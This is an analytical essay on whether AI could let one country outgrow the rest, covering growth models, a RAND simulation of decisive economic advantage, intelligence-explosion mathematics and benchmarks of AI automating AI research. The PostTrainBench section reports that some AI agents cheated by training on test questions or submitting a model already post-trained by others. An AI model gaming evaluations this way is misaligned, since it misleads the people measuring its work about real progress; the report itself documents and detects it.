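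He also considers a route to dominance through unclaimed resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system would have far more energy than all the others combined. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of those resources, especially if the others saw what was at stake.

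A country could make a temporary lead permanent even if it claimed resources in space only in proportion to its share of world output. Suppose one country has reached 90 percent of world output through better technology. Eventually it will have little left to discover, and the others will catch up. If it has claimed 90 percent of the solar system by then, they can match its technology and still be much poorer. This matters only after a country has pulled far ahead on Earth, so it doesn't support the argument if other countries prevent such a lead by copying the technology.

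### Economists' doubts about explosive growth

Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much, as Davidson acknowledges. In an earlier report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), he argued that it could lead to explosive growth, which he defined as the world economy growing by more than 30 percent a year. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. His explanation is that more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke in the late 19th century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output grew. AI could restore it by doing the work that additional people would have done.

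Standard growth theory gives this idea some support. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate under almost any standard assumptions, but that automating research alone might not. They also show that a fixed resource such as land can stop growth from accelerating indefinitely. If land accounts for 5 percent of income, growth settles at a constant exponential rate, which is 20 times the rate at which technology improves and more than ten times the growth rate before automation.

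This change matters more for dominance than the speed does. Two countries whose technology improved at the same rate would stop diverging, however fast they both grew. But a leader whose technology improved half a percentage point a year faster would grow 10 points a year faster. Whether it kept that advantage would depend on how well it could prevent others from copying its technology.

A more common reason for doubt is that production involves many tasks, and the ones that machines cannot do hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. In their model, doing an unlimited amount of one task adds little to output if the others remain scarce. They fit the model to American data and find that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as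 fast as the computer industry has, output explodes, but not until about 2060.

Those dates could easily be wrong. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they call "heroic". Their slower forecast also assumes that AI resembles earlier kinds of automation, which people who expect an intelligence explosion deny.

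Weak links do not always lead to such slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which AI does 90 percent of tasks almost without limit and all other resources move to the remaining 10 percent. Under a fairly standard assumption about how much the tasks depend on one another, output rises 100-fold. That growth would be explosive unless it took much longer than a decade. They warn that there may not be nearly enough computing power for so much AI labour, and put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even.

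*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds much faster growth. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. The paper therefore differs from Jones and Tonetti largely on how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks, which growth theory cannot predict.

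Most forecasters expect much slower growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists and several other groups, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists expected the American economy to grow about 2.5 percent a year. They gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial work faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5 percent, with an 80 percent chance that it would be between 1 and 7 percent.

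Growth like that would not let one country outgrow the rest of the world in a generation. If the United States grew by 3.5 percent a year for 20 years and the rest of the world by 2.5 percent, the US share of world output would rise from 25 to about 29 percent. If the United States grew by 7 percent a year instead, its share would reach about 44 percent, still below the threshold.

The economists' reasons included slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of chips and energy, and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a rich country. The lack of precedent is not very persuasive, because modern growth had no precedent before the Industrial Revolution either. Slow adoption and shortages are better reasons. But if robots could do nearly all industrial work, including making more robots, Trammell and Korinek's results suggest that 3.5 percent would be surprisingly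 low. Only lasting obstacles would keep growth at that level until 2050.

A country could gain other kinds of power even if its economy grew slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may hasten its dangers, since breaking one link can disable the whole chain. An AI that excelled only at software could do great damage by hacking a financial system. This fits Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which the leader disables its enemies' forces before its own economy changes.

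### How selling AI abroad affects the lead

If growth does become superexponential, selling AI abroad makes a country richer now but helps its rivals catch up. In the example with 60 and 40 units, suppose a sale immediately adds one unit to each side's output. Both sides grow faster, but the leader's advantage falls from 8 years and 4 months to 8 years. To keep its full advantage, the leader would have to gain about 2.3 units from a sale that gave the buyer one. Foreign customers therefore still matter in Davidson's theory, because selling to some of them shrinks the leader's advantage, and market share could indicate how much of its lead a country has given up through sales.

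Refusing to sell also leaves less money for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop in which output pays for more computing power, which improves AI and raises output again. The loop can apply to a country's output or a single company's revenue, and it is already running for companies.

The leader could try to sell products that earn money without teaching buyers much. Kokotajlo imagined a leading company selling drugs, films, games and software abroad, spending the proceeds on raw materials and labour, and keeping its best industrial technology for itself. That would be easier for a monopoly than for a country with several competing AI companies, any of which could profit by selling what the others held back.

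## A simulation of a leading and a following economy

Whether one country can outgrow the others depends on whether its advantages reinforce one another faster than followers can copy them. Tobias Sytsma, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, built a simulation to find out when that happens. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) defines its title as a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening a lead until the follower can no longer realistically restore the balance in time to matter.

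A decisive economic advantage differs from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage because it doesn't involve force. A country could have one without being able to coerce anyone, or wanting to. A country that is far ahead could also lack one if its lead is shrinking.

### The gaps and how they affect one another

The model has a leader and a follower, each of which can be a country or a group of countries. Sytsma tracks four gaps between them:

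- Technology (Δx) is how productive each unit of labour is, whether a person or an AI supplies it.
- Deployment (Δz) is how far each side has multiplied its workforce by putting AI to work. If every worker is joined by AI that does the work of three more people, the workforce has grown fourfold.
- Hardware (Δh) is the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI.
- Capital (Δκ) is all other machines, buildings and equipment, per worker.

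Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. Zero means the two sides are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Technology, deployment and capital determine the gap in income per person (Δy). If investment responds quickly and costs the same on both sides, the income gap is Δx + Δz, so a leader with twice the technology and three times the deployment has six times the income per person. If investment responds slowly, the income gap starts smaller and grows as the leader builds capital.

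Three equations describe how the gaps change each year:

Change in Δx = φ + λx · Δx + β · (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

Change in Δz = ξ + ρ · Δx + λz · Δz − τ · (the amount by which Δz exceeds Δh, if it does)

Change in Δh = ψ + μ · Δy + λh · Δh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
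| λx | How fast the technology gap closes by itself (if negative) or widens by itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much developers improve the technology by learning from its use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
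| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How strongly higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The three λ terms cover copying and catching up. A λx of −0.14 would halve the technology gap every five years if nothing else affected it. A positive λx means better AI helps the leader improve its AI further, and Sytsma counts every such case as an intelligence explosion.

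### When a lead grows without an intelligence explosion

A lead can grow even if λx is negative. Better technology leads to more deployment, developers learn from that deployment, and what they learn improves the technology again. Sytsma calls this loop a flywheel. When hardware is plentiful, it overcomes the follower's efforts to catch up if

β · ρ > λx · λz

To see why, suppose the technology gap is 1. This raises the deployment gap by ρ a year, while the follower's catching up reduces it, so the deployment gap settles at ρ/|λz|. Learning from deployment then adds β times the deployment gap to the technology gap each year. The lead grows if this addition is larger than |λx|, the yearly loss from copying.

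Sytsma illustrates the model with several archetypes, each with its own values. In the flywheel archetype, β and ρ are both 0.9, and λx and λz are both −0.2. The left side of the condition is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows. In the scaling wall archetype, where progress stalls, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and λx and λz are both −0.25. The left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

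The ranges in the table make this condition easy to meet. Midway through their ranges, β and ρ multiply to 0.25, while the right side can never exceed 0.108 when λx is negative. What usually stops the flywheel is a shortage of hardware. Once the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows, further growth depends on a different loop, in which it spends part of its extra income on hardware, runs more AI and learns more from it. If investment responds quickly, that loop sustains a growing lead when

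β · μ > λx · (λh + μ)

The flywheel archetype also passes this test, by 0.09 to 0.02, but its lead grows much more slowly. The logarithm of the gap would eventually double about every year with unlimited hardware, but only about every four and a half years with scarce hardware.

In an archetype that Sytsma calls the stable gap, the lead would grow if hardware were unlimited, because the flywheel condition holds (0.08 against 0.0225). But with the chip shortage, the reinvestment condition fails (0.01 against 0.015), so the gap halves in about 30 years. A chip shortage can therefore protect a follower, unless the leader is rich enough to overcome it by building more hardware.

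### Results of the 4,000 runs

Sytsma did not know the true values of most of these parameters, so he ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Each run covered 20 years, with fast investment in half the runs and slow investment in the rest.

The two sides converged in about 20 percent of runs. The length of the head start had little effect on how often they converged, because it doesn't affect whether feedback is stronger than copying. But it did affect how far ahead the leader got in 20 years. The share of runs in which the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower ranged from 39 percent, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62 percent, with a two-year head start and fast investment.

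A hundredfold gap after 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If the two sides had equal populations and the leader spent a tenth of its output on AI hardware, its hardware spending would be ten times the follower's entire output.

In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but had not reached a factor of 100 by year 20. On average, the leader in these runs was only about 30 percent richer than the follower. These runs meet the mathematical test for a decisive economic advantage, but a government would have trouble telling them apart from ordinary competition.

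Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent included an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the others, or 4 percent of the total, and the flywheel alone drove two. In an online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest explosions took about three years.

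Even three years is slow by Aschenbrenner's standards, though the kind of attack he has in mind would not require a hundredfold difference in income.

### What the results imply for market share

Sytsma also tested how the follower might respond. He took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, went back to the point when the leader was five times as rich, and changed some parameters to represent a policy.

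One policy, which he calls ecosystem containment, limits adoption of the leader's AI in third countries through common standards, procurement rules and lists of trusted suppliers. Its medium version reduces ρ by 20 percent and β by 10 percent, and makes the deployment gap close slightly faster. The other, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to chips, technology and supply chains. Its medium version reduces β and μ by 20 percent, increases the effect of hardware shortages by 40 percent, and lowers λx by 0.04. The weak version of each policy changes the parameters by half as much as the medium version, and the strong version by one and a half times as much.

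| Policy | Hundredfold gaps averted with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gaps averted without one |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting adoption in third countries | 0.3% to 0.8% | 10% to 19% |
| Denying chips and technology | 3% to 12% | 30% to 93% |

In runs with an intelligence explosion, losing third markets makes almost no difference to the leader. Of the simulation's results, this comes closest to directly supporting the claim that market share is irrelevant. In runs without an explosion, foreign adoption matters somewhat, but much less than access to chips and technology. The figures for that case come from only about 80 runs, so 10 percent is about eight runs.

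Sytsma found that acting earlier usually helped more than acting more forcefully. With an explosion, strong denial averted about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if the follower started early. The argument concerns customers won before takeoff, and the test at a fivefold gap also provides little evidence about them. The leader is already far ahead when the gap is fivefold, and losing customers then may matter much less than never having had them.

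A more basic difficulty in drawing conclusions about market share is that the model has no foreign customers. The two sides do not trade, and there are no third countries. Sytsma had to guess how losing foreign markets would change the parameters. His containment policy leaves μ unchanged, so it covers the loss of users and of what developers learn from them but does not weaken the link between income and hardware. If foreign customers matter mainly because they pay for data centres, the 10 to 19 percent is probably too low.

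The simulations also don't cover a contest between a country with better technology and one with wider adoption, which is what supporters of the two views disagree about. In every run, any head start in technology, deployment or hardware goes to the same side.

Solving Sytsma's equations for a divided lead, assuming plentiful hardware, gives a rough idea of the outcome. In the flywheel archetype, the two kinds of advantage count equally, so a country whose technology was twice as good would eventually pull ahead only if its rival's deployment advantage was less than twofold. In the intelligence-explosion archetype, the same country would pull ahead against a deployment advantage of up to about fivefold. Adoption still matters in that case because developers learn from it. If β were zero, adoption would have no effect on who ended up with the better technology.

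In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek's R1 model seemed to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Sytsma says this greater efficiency narrowed the gap in technology but not the gaps in deployment or hardware. He thinks China's ability to build infrastructure and deploy AI at scale could give it an advantage even if another country reaches the frontier first and has better models. Export controls that only protect the American lead in models may therefore not be enough.

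*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of simulation, comparing the American and Chinese economies. As long as AI mainly helps people do their jobs, the United States keeps a stable lead in output. Once AI works independently, growth depends more on how many AI agents a country runs and how capable they are. China could then narrow the gap, and under some conditions overtake the United States, by running more agents and improving them. Running more agents at home requires chips and electricity, but a country could have plenty of both without selling much AI abroad.

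### How much the results depend on assuming an explosion

Sytsma writes in his summary that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions", and cites as evidence that between 40 and 60 percent of runs reached a hundredfold gap. This is misleading because he drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five draws in eight were above zero and assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Within the ranges he used, a positive λx always produces a growing lead.

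The share of runs that reach a hundredfold gap therefore depends mostly on the range, so it is more useful to separate the two cases. Of the 4,000 runs, about 2,500 should have had a positive λx, and therefore an explosion, and 1,942 of these reached a hundredfold gap, or roughly 78 percent. About 1,500 should have had a negative λx, and only 82 of these reached a hundredfold gap, or roughly 5 percent. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion a 10 percent chance, and accepted everything else in the model, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 percent, compared with 78 percent for someone who was sure of an explosion.

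The simulation can't help decide between these people. For that, the relevant evidence is how much AI is actually speeding up AI research.

Sytsma's "explosion" label also covers very different speeds. A λx of 0.05 counts as an explosion, although the logarithm of the technology gap would take about 14 years to double. At 0.50, it would double in less than a year and a half.

He derived the upper limit of 0.50 from estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of how much automation could speed up AI research:

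1. Better software recently doubled the effective computing power of AI about every six months. In logarithms, that is growth of about 1.4 a year.
2. Automating the research might make this progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma uses four, so the leader gains an extra 3 × 1.4, or 4.2 a year.
3. He assumes that only half of software progress matters for technology in the wider economy, which leaves 2.1.
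4. He assumes that only a quarter of the extra speed survives as a lead after others have copied what they can. That leaves about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.50.

The last two steps are rough. Sytsma supports the half with evidence that better algorithms account for about 40 to 60 percent of progress in leading AI systems, but he chose the quarter for simplicity. The limit would be about 1 if half the speed-up survived and about 0.2 if a tenth did.

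A more serious problem is that the calculation produces the wrong kind of number for λx. It gives a fixed amount by which the logarithm of the gap grows each year, but the model multiplies λx by the existing gap, so the yearly increase keeps getting bigger.

Suppose the leader's technology starts out twice as good as the follower's. If the logarithm of the gap grows by a fixed 0.53 a year, the leader's technology will be about 400 times as good after ten years. If λx is 0.50 instead, that factor will have 45 digits, even without help from deployment. An intelligence explosion might accelerate like this for a while, since each improvement could speed up the next. But the calculation doesn't show that it would, or how strong the effect would be.

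The equations allow such absurd numbers because the parameters stay the same however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the leader would end up with a very large but finite advantage. Catching up might get easier because a follower that is far behind has more to copy, but it might not if the leader's best technology were too advanced for the follower to understand or build.

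The choice of numbers also affects the finding that denial rarely works against an explosion. Even the strong version of denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so a λx of 0.30 falls to 0.24 and the explosion continues. A policy that cut off most of the leader's chip supply might slow its research far more. The simulation shows that small interventions fail against a strong explosion, which is less surprising than the claim that interventions in general fail.

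### Other limits of the model

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly in every kind of work. In an appendix, he considers what would happen if people remained necessary for some tasks. Adding more AI would then increase output by less, as in the weak-links models of Jones and Tonetti. He finds that a decisive economic advantage would still be possible, and that the gap could be larger or smaller depending on how much AI each side already used. But he ran the 4,000 simulations only with perfect substitution.

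The model also leaves out alliances, which matter a great deal in Davidson's. If the follower could join with other countries, its hardware and income might be much greater than the simulation allows. An alliance could also help the leader.

The model compares income per person, but total output, which also depends on population, is usually what matters for military spending or buying chips. China has about four times as many people as the United States. If income per person in the United States were a hundred times China's, its total output would be about 25 times China's, still an enormous advantage. If income per person were the same in both countries, China's economy would be about four times as large.

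The simulation leaves out military power, and Sytsma leaves open how a decisive economic advantage would lead to it. The simulation therefore tests whether a lead can last and produce wealth, but not whether that wealth produces military power or whether rivals would attack first. It also assumes that the leader's AI follows instructions.

### Whether sales pay for the frontier

People who think market share matters can reply that customers pay for the research and data centres that keep a country at the frontier. The reinvestment loop is a mathematical version of this objection.

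The simulation gives the objection some support. When there was no intelligence explosion, the reinvestment loop produced nearly all the hundredfold gaps. But it did so within 20 years in only about 5 percent of the runs where λx was negative, even though the range for μ let a country put up to about 10 percent of its output into AI infrastructure each year, which Sytsma compares to a wartime mobilisation.

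The loop also runs on the income of the whole economy, most of which need not come from selling AI, at home or abroad. A government could tax other industries to pay for data centres. For an explosion, the objection applies mainly to the years before it starts. The simulation doesn't cover those years because it begins with AI that can already replace human workers.

Those earlier years are expensive. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). Revenue therefore covered a little less than half of its costs on that measure, which were about $21 billion. The rest had to come from other sources, chiefly investors. OpenAI was raising more money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3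 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

This shows that a company can stay near the frontier while its customers pay for only half of what it does, though it doesn't show that customers are unnecessary. Investors probably wouldn't value OpenAI at over a trillion dollars if they expected it to stop selling to customers, unless they thought superintelligence would repay them in some other way.

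About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to a Chinese-language news item from Eastmoney, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion. If a third of that quarter's revenue was foreign, the company's reserves could replace all foreign revenue at that level for almost six years.

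But Anthropic needs the reserves for other things. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can meet those commitments only if its revenue grows enormously or investors provide far more money, and losing a third of its market would make both harder. So the objection is right that sales matter before takeoff, and foreign sales are large enough that losing them would affect a developer.

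Companies fund research from revenue, though, not market share. If American companies went from 80 percent of a $100 billion market to 50 percent of a $400 billion one, their revenue would rise from $80 billion to $200 billion. The United States would be losing by Sacks's measure, but its developers would have two and a half times as much money to spend.

Revenue also depends on having good models. Mowshowitz attributes a slowdown in Anthropic's growth partly to a period when its models were less competitive in practice. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its AI. On that view, a developer that put sales ahead of research would eventually lose sales too.

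## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Sytsma's results depended heavily on whether an intelligence explosion was under way, and the simulation couldn't show how likely one is. AI companies do use AI in their research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says some observers think fully automated research is on the way and could make progress much faster, while others regard AI as one more software tool.

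### When progress accelerates and when it fizzles

In an intelligence explosion driven by software, AI finds better algorithms, which let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that once AI can do all the research, the growth in the AI workforce could more than make up for this added difficulty, even without more chips.

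The balance depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, and slows down if r is below 1. The invented cases below assume that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

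| r | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 186 |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 24 |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 |

If r is 2, the time between doublings shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 21 months. If r is 1.2, progress still accelerates, but five doublings take 24 months instead of 30, a speedup too small to call an explosion.

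Progress can be fast at first even if it later fizzles out. If automation immediately made research eight times as fast, the first doubling would take about three weeks. Even with r at 0.5, the lab would get four doublings in a little over 11 months, compared with two years at the old pace. The fifth would take another year.

Eth and Davidson conclude from data on how past research improved AI algorithms that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, which means r could be above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden combine r with the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of what software can do. They also allow for the fact that doubling the number of researchers working at once doesn't double the results. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less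 than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. These are years of progress at recent rates, from better chips as well as better software.

These figures describe what would happen after AI had fully automated the research, not how likely that is to happen soon. They are also guesses based on thin evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds some signs of increasing returns, but argues that the data are weak and the models misspecified, and calls for experiments to measure the returns directly. AI companies were adding researchers and chips at the same time, so it is unclear from historical data how much progress more researchers alone would have produced.

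### Ord on the length of each cycle

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the mathematics behind such estimates. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, starts from a standard equation in growth theory:

Rate of change of A = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, L equals the computing power, C, multiplied by A, so the equation becomes:

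Rate of change of A = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

With C fixed, growth accelerates beyond an exponential if λ is larger than β. This is the same threshold as before, because r in the table is λ divided by β. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which also has a threshold of 1.)

Above the threshold, this equation always reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord traces the result to the assumption that AI improves itself continuously. But a lab has to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and proves that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the generation time has any minimum, even enormous gains in each cycle can't take capability to infinity in a finite time.

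In a simple example from 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff supposed that computer speeds take two years to double, and that AI running on those computers then takes over the work of improving them. The next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months, so speeds would become infinite after four years. Ord doubts that the time between generations could keep falling like this. Developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades, and improving how a lab trains its models takes months. AI can revise the software tools around a model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from that to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

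He therefore thinks that progress during an explosion might accelerate as AI replaced human researchers, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off as AI approached some limit.

The argument about market share doesn't require infinitely capable AI, because a country could dominate with less. If each cycle doubled AI's capability and took a month, capability would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. If each cycle took six months, it would grow fourfold. The length of the shortest practical cycle therefore matters more than whether the curve has a singularity. Ord suggests that governments could require leading labs to report their generation times.

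Ord also warns that returns over a limited period can't show whether growth will eventually explode. Another difficulty is that A measures efficiency, not intelligence. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, and he thinks performance may level off on problems without such a check. If so, even unlimited efficiency might leave AI mediocre at some kinds of work, possibly including military strategy, since no one can check a war plan the way a computer checks a proof.

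### Thorstad's objections

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) as possibly one of the two strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs strong evidence and that its defenders rely on implausible assumptions about growth. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physical limits eventually stop hardware improvements. He also points out that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance, for example in chess.

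The objection that ideas get harder to find doesn't settle the matter, since r already accounts for it. The outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. The chess example depends on the scale used. As Ord notes, chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating system, but the Elo scale is logarithmic, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a given player.

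Thorstad's point about slow steps is harder to answer. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff has to explain how AI would get past the slowest parts of research, though the point doesn't rule out a fast takeoff.

### The compute bottleneck

Computing power is the most obvious bottleneck. Eth and Davidson discuss how training a model from scratch takes months and how testing new algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power. A million AI researchers sharing chips previously used by a thousand people would spend most of their time waiting.

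Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient, so AI could keep speeding them up. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model, a lab can train an equally good one in half the time or run twice as many experiments. It can also improve an existing model without starting again, by training it further or giving it better tools.

How much efficiency gains speed up AI research depends on how large the experiments need to be. If a small test reliably predicts what will happen in a large model, each gain lets researchers run more tests. If researchers can learn what they need only from models close to the frontier, and those models keep getting bigger, the gains may go into training larger models instead of speeding up research.

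A severe bottleneck would make a fast takeoff less likely, but it would also make chips more valuable. That supports Anthropic's view that a large compute advantage can preserve a lead. It also makes customers more important, because chips are expensive and revenue from customers helps pay for them.

### What AI companies report about their own research

The most direct measurement is in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report Google published in October. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved.

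AI can take over some parts of research without speeding up the whole very much. If coding takes 20 percent of a project's time and planning and experiments take the rest, AI that codes ten times as fast shortens the project by only 18 percent.

But Google's finding doesn't prove that AI contributed little. If ideas were getting harder to find, progress might have slowed down without it.

In late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so AI could be a major factor while people still direct the work. The article also links self-improvement to a faster release schedule, but a company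 can release models more often without improving them any faster.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, made a stronger claim in an essay calling for slower frontier development. He wrote that AI progress had sped up noticeably since the summer of 2026, and that an important reason was AI's growing role in building its successors. The Chinese-language article that reports this, 凤凰网's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026), gives no figures for the acceleration or for AI's share of it. More chips and more staff could also have contributed. According to the same article, OpenAI agreed with Amodei and called the pace of development an important topic of internal discussion in recent weeks.

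When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated AI research intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space. An intern still needs someone to choose the problems and check the work. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in a livestream a target of March 2028 for a "true automated AI researcher". Pachocki's remark suggests that OpenAI is progressing towards that goal, but it is a judgement about one model's abilities, not a measurement of the speed of research.

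AI companies also have financial reasons to talk about self-improvement. The Next Web reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called it "a key component of the AI investment thesis" and admitted that current revenue can't justify the spending on AI. If he is right, investors are partly paying for the chance of an intelligence explosion, so a developer's ability to raise money for chips doesn't depend only on its sales. That weakens the objection that a country needs customers to reach the frontier. But Sekhon also warned of a possible "air pocket", and a company with plenty of customers would be better able to survive one.

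### PostTrainBench

Independent tests avoid these motives but cover much smaller pieces of research. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured whether AI agents could carry out post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent got a small raw model, one powerful chip, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one test. The agents had to find their own data and write their own training code. The four models and seven tests made 28 combinations.

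The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2 percent. The raw models scored 7.5 percent, and their developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1 percent. Agents had improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored only 9.9 percent.

Much of the gain over the raw models is less impressive than it looks, because the raw models had been losing many points by not answering in the right format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the raw models scored 18.1 percent without any training. Ten hours of work by the best agent improved on that score by only about five points.

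The agents did best on narrow tasks with a clear score. One trained Google's small Gemma model to score 89 percent on a test of calling software functions correctly, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. But Google was building a general assistant, while the agent was training the model for that one test. On competition mathematics and creative writing, the agents barely improved the models.

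Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a model that someone else had already post-trained. Rank and colleagues used another AI to detect this and gave those runs the raw model's score. In an automated lab, this kind of cheating would make progress look faster than it was.

The scores date from March 2026 and are already old. *TrainExplorer* (2026) applies the benchmark to newer agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several methods that have raised scores by giving agents a more structured way to work, and aims to train models to do post-training themselves. Even a perfect score would show only that agents can apply known methods to small models, not that they can invent better methods or decide what a frontier lab should try next.

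### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tests models on its own staff's work and holds them to the standard it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tasks, which include planning research projects and designing graphics. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 percent.

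A month later, Kelly Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two were roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, and have trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

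If models are also weak at choosing what to try and recognising an important result in AI research, a lab can't yet leave them to run the whole process, because the last stage of automation would need those skills. But Epoch studies AI and doesn't build frontier models, so its tasks may be a poor guide to work inside a lab with millions of experiments to learn from. A model can also save a researcher a lot of time without meeting the standard for an employee. And the best average score rose by 17 points in about a month, so a failure in November 2026 is weak evidence that models will still fail in 2028.

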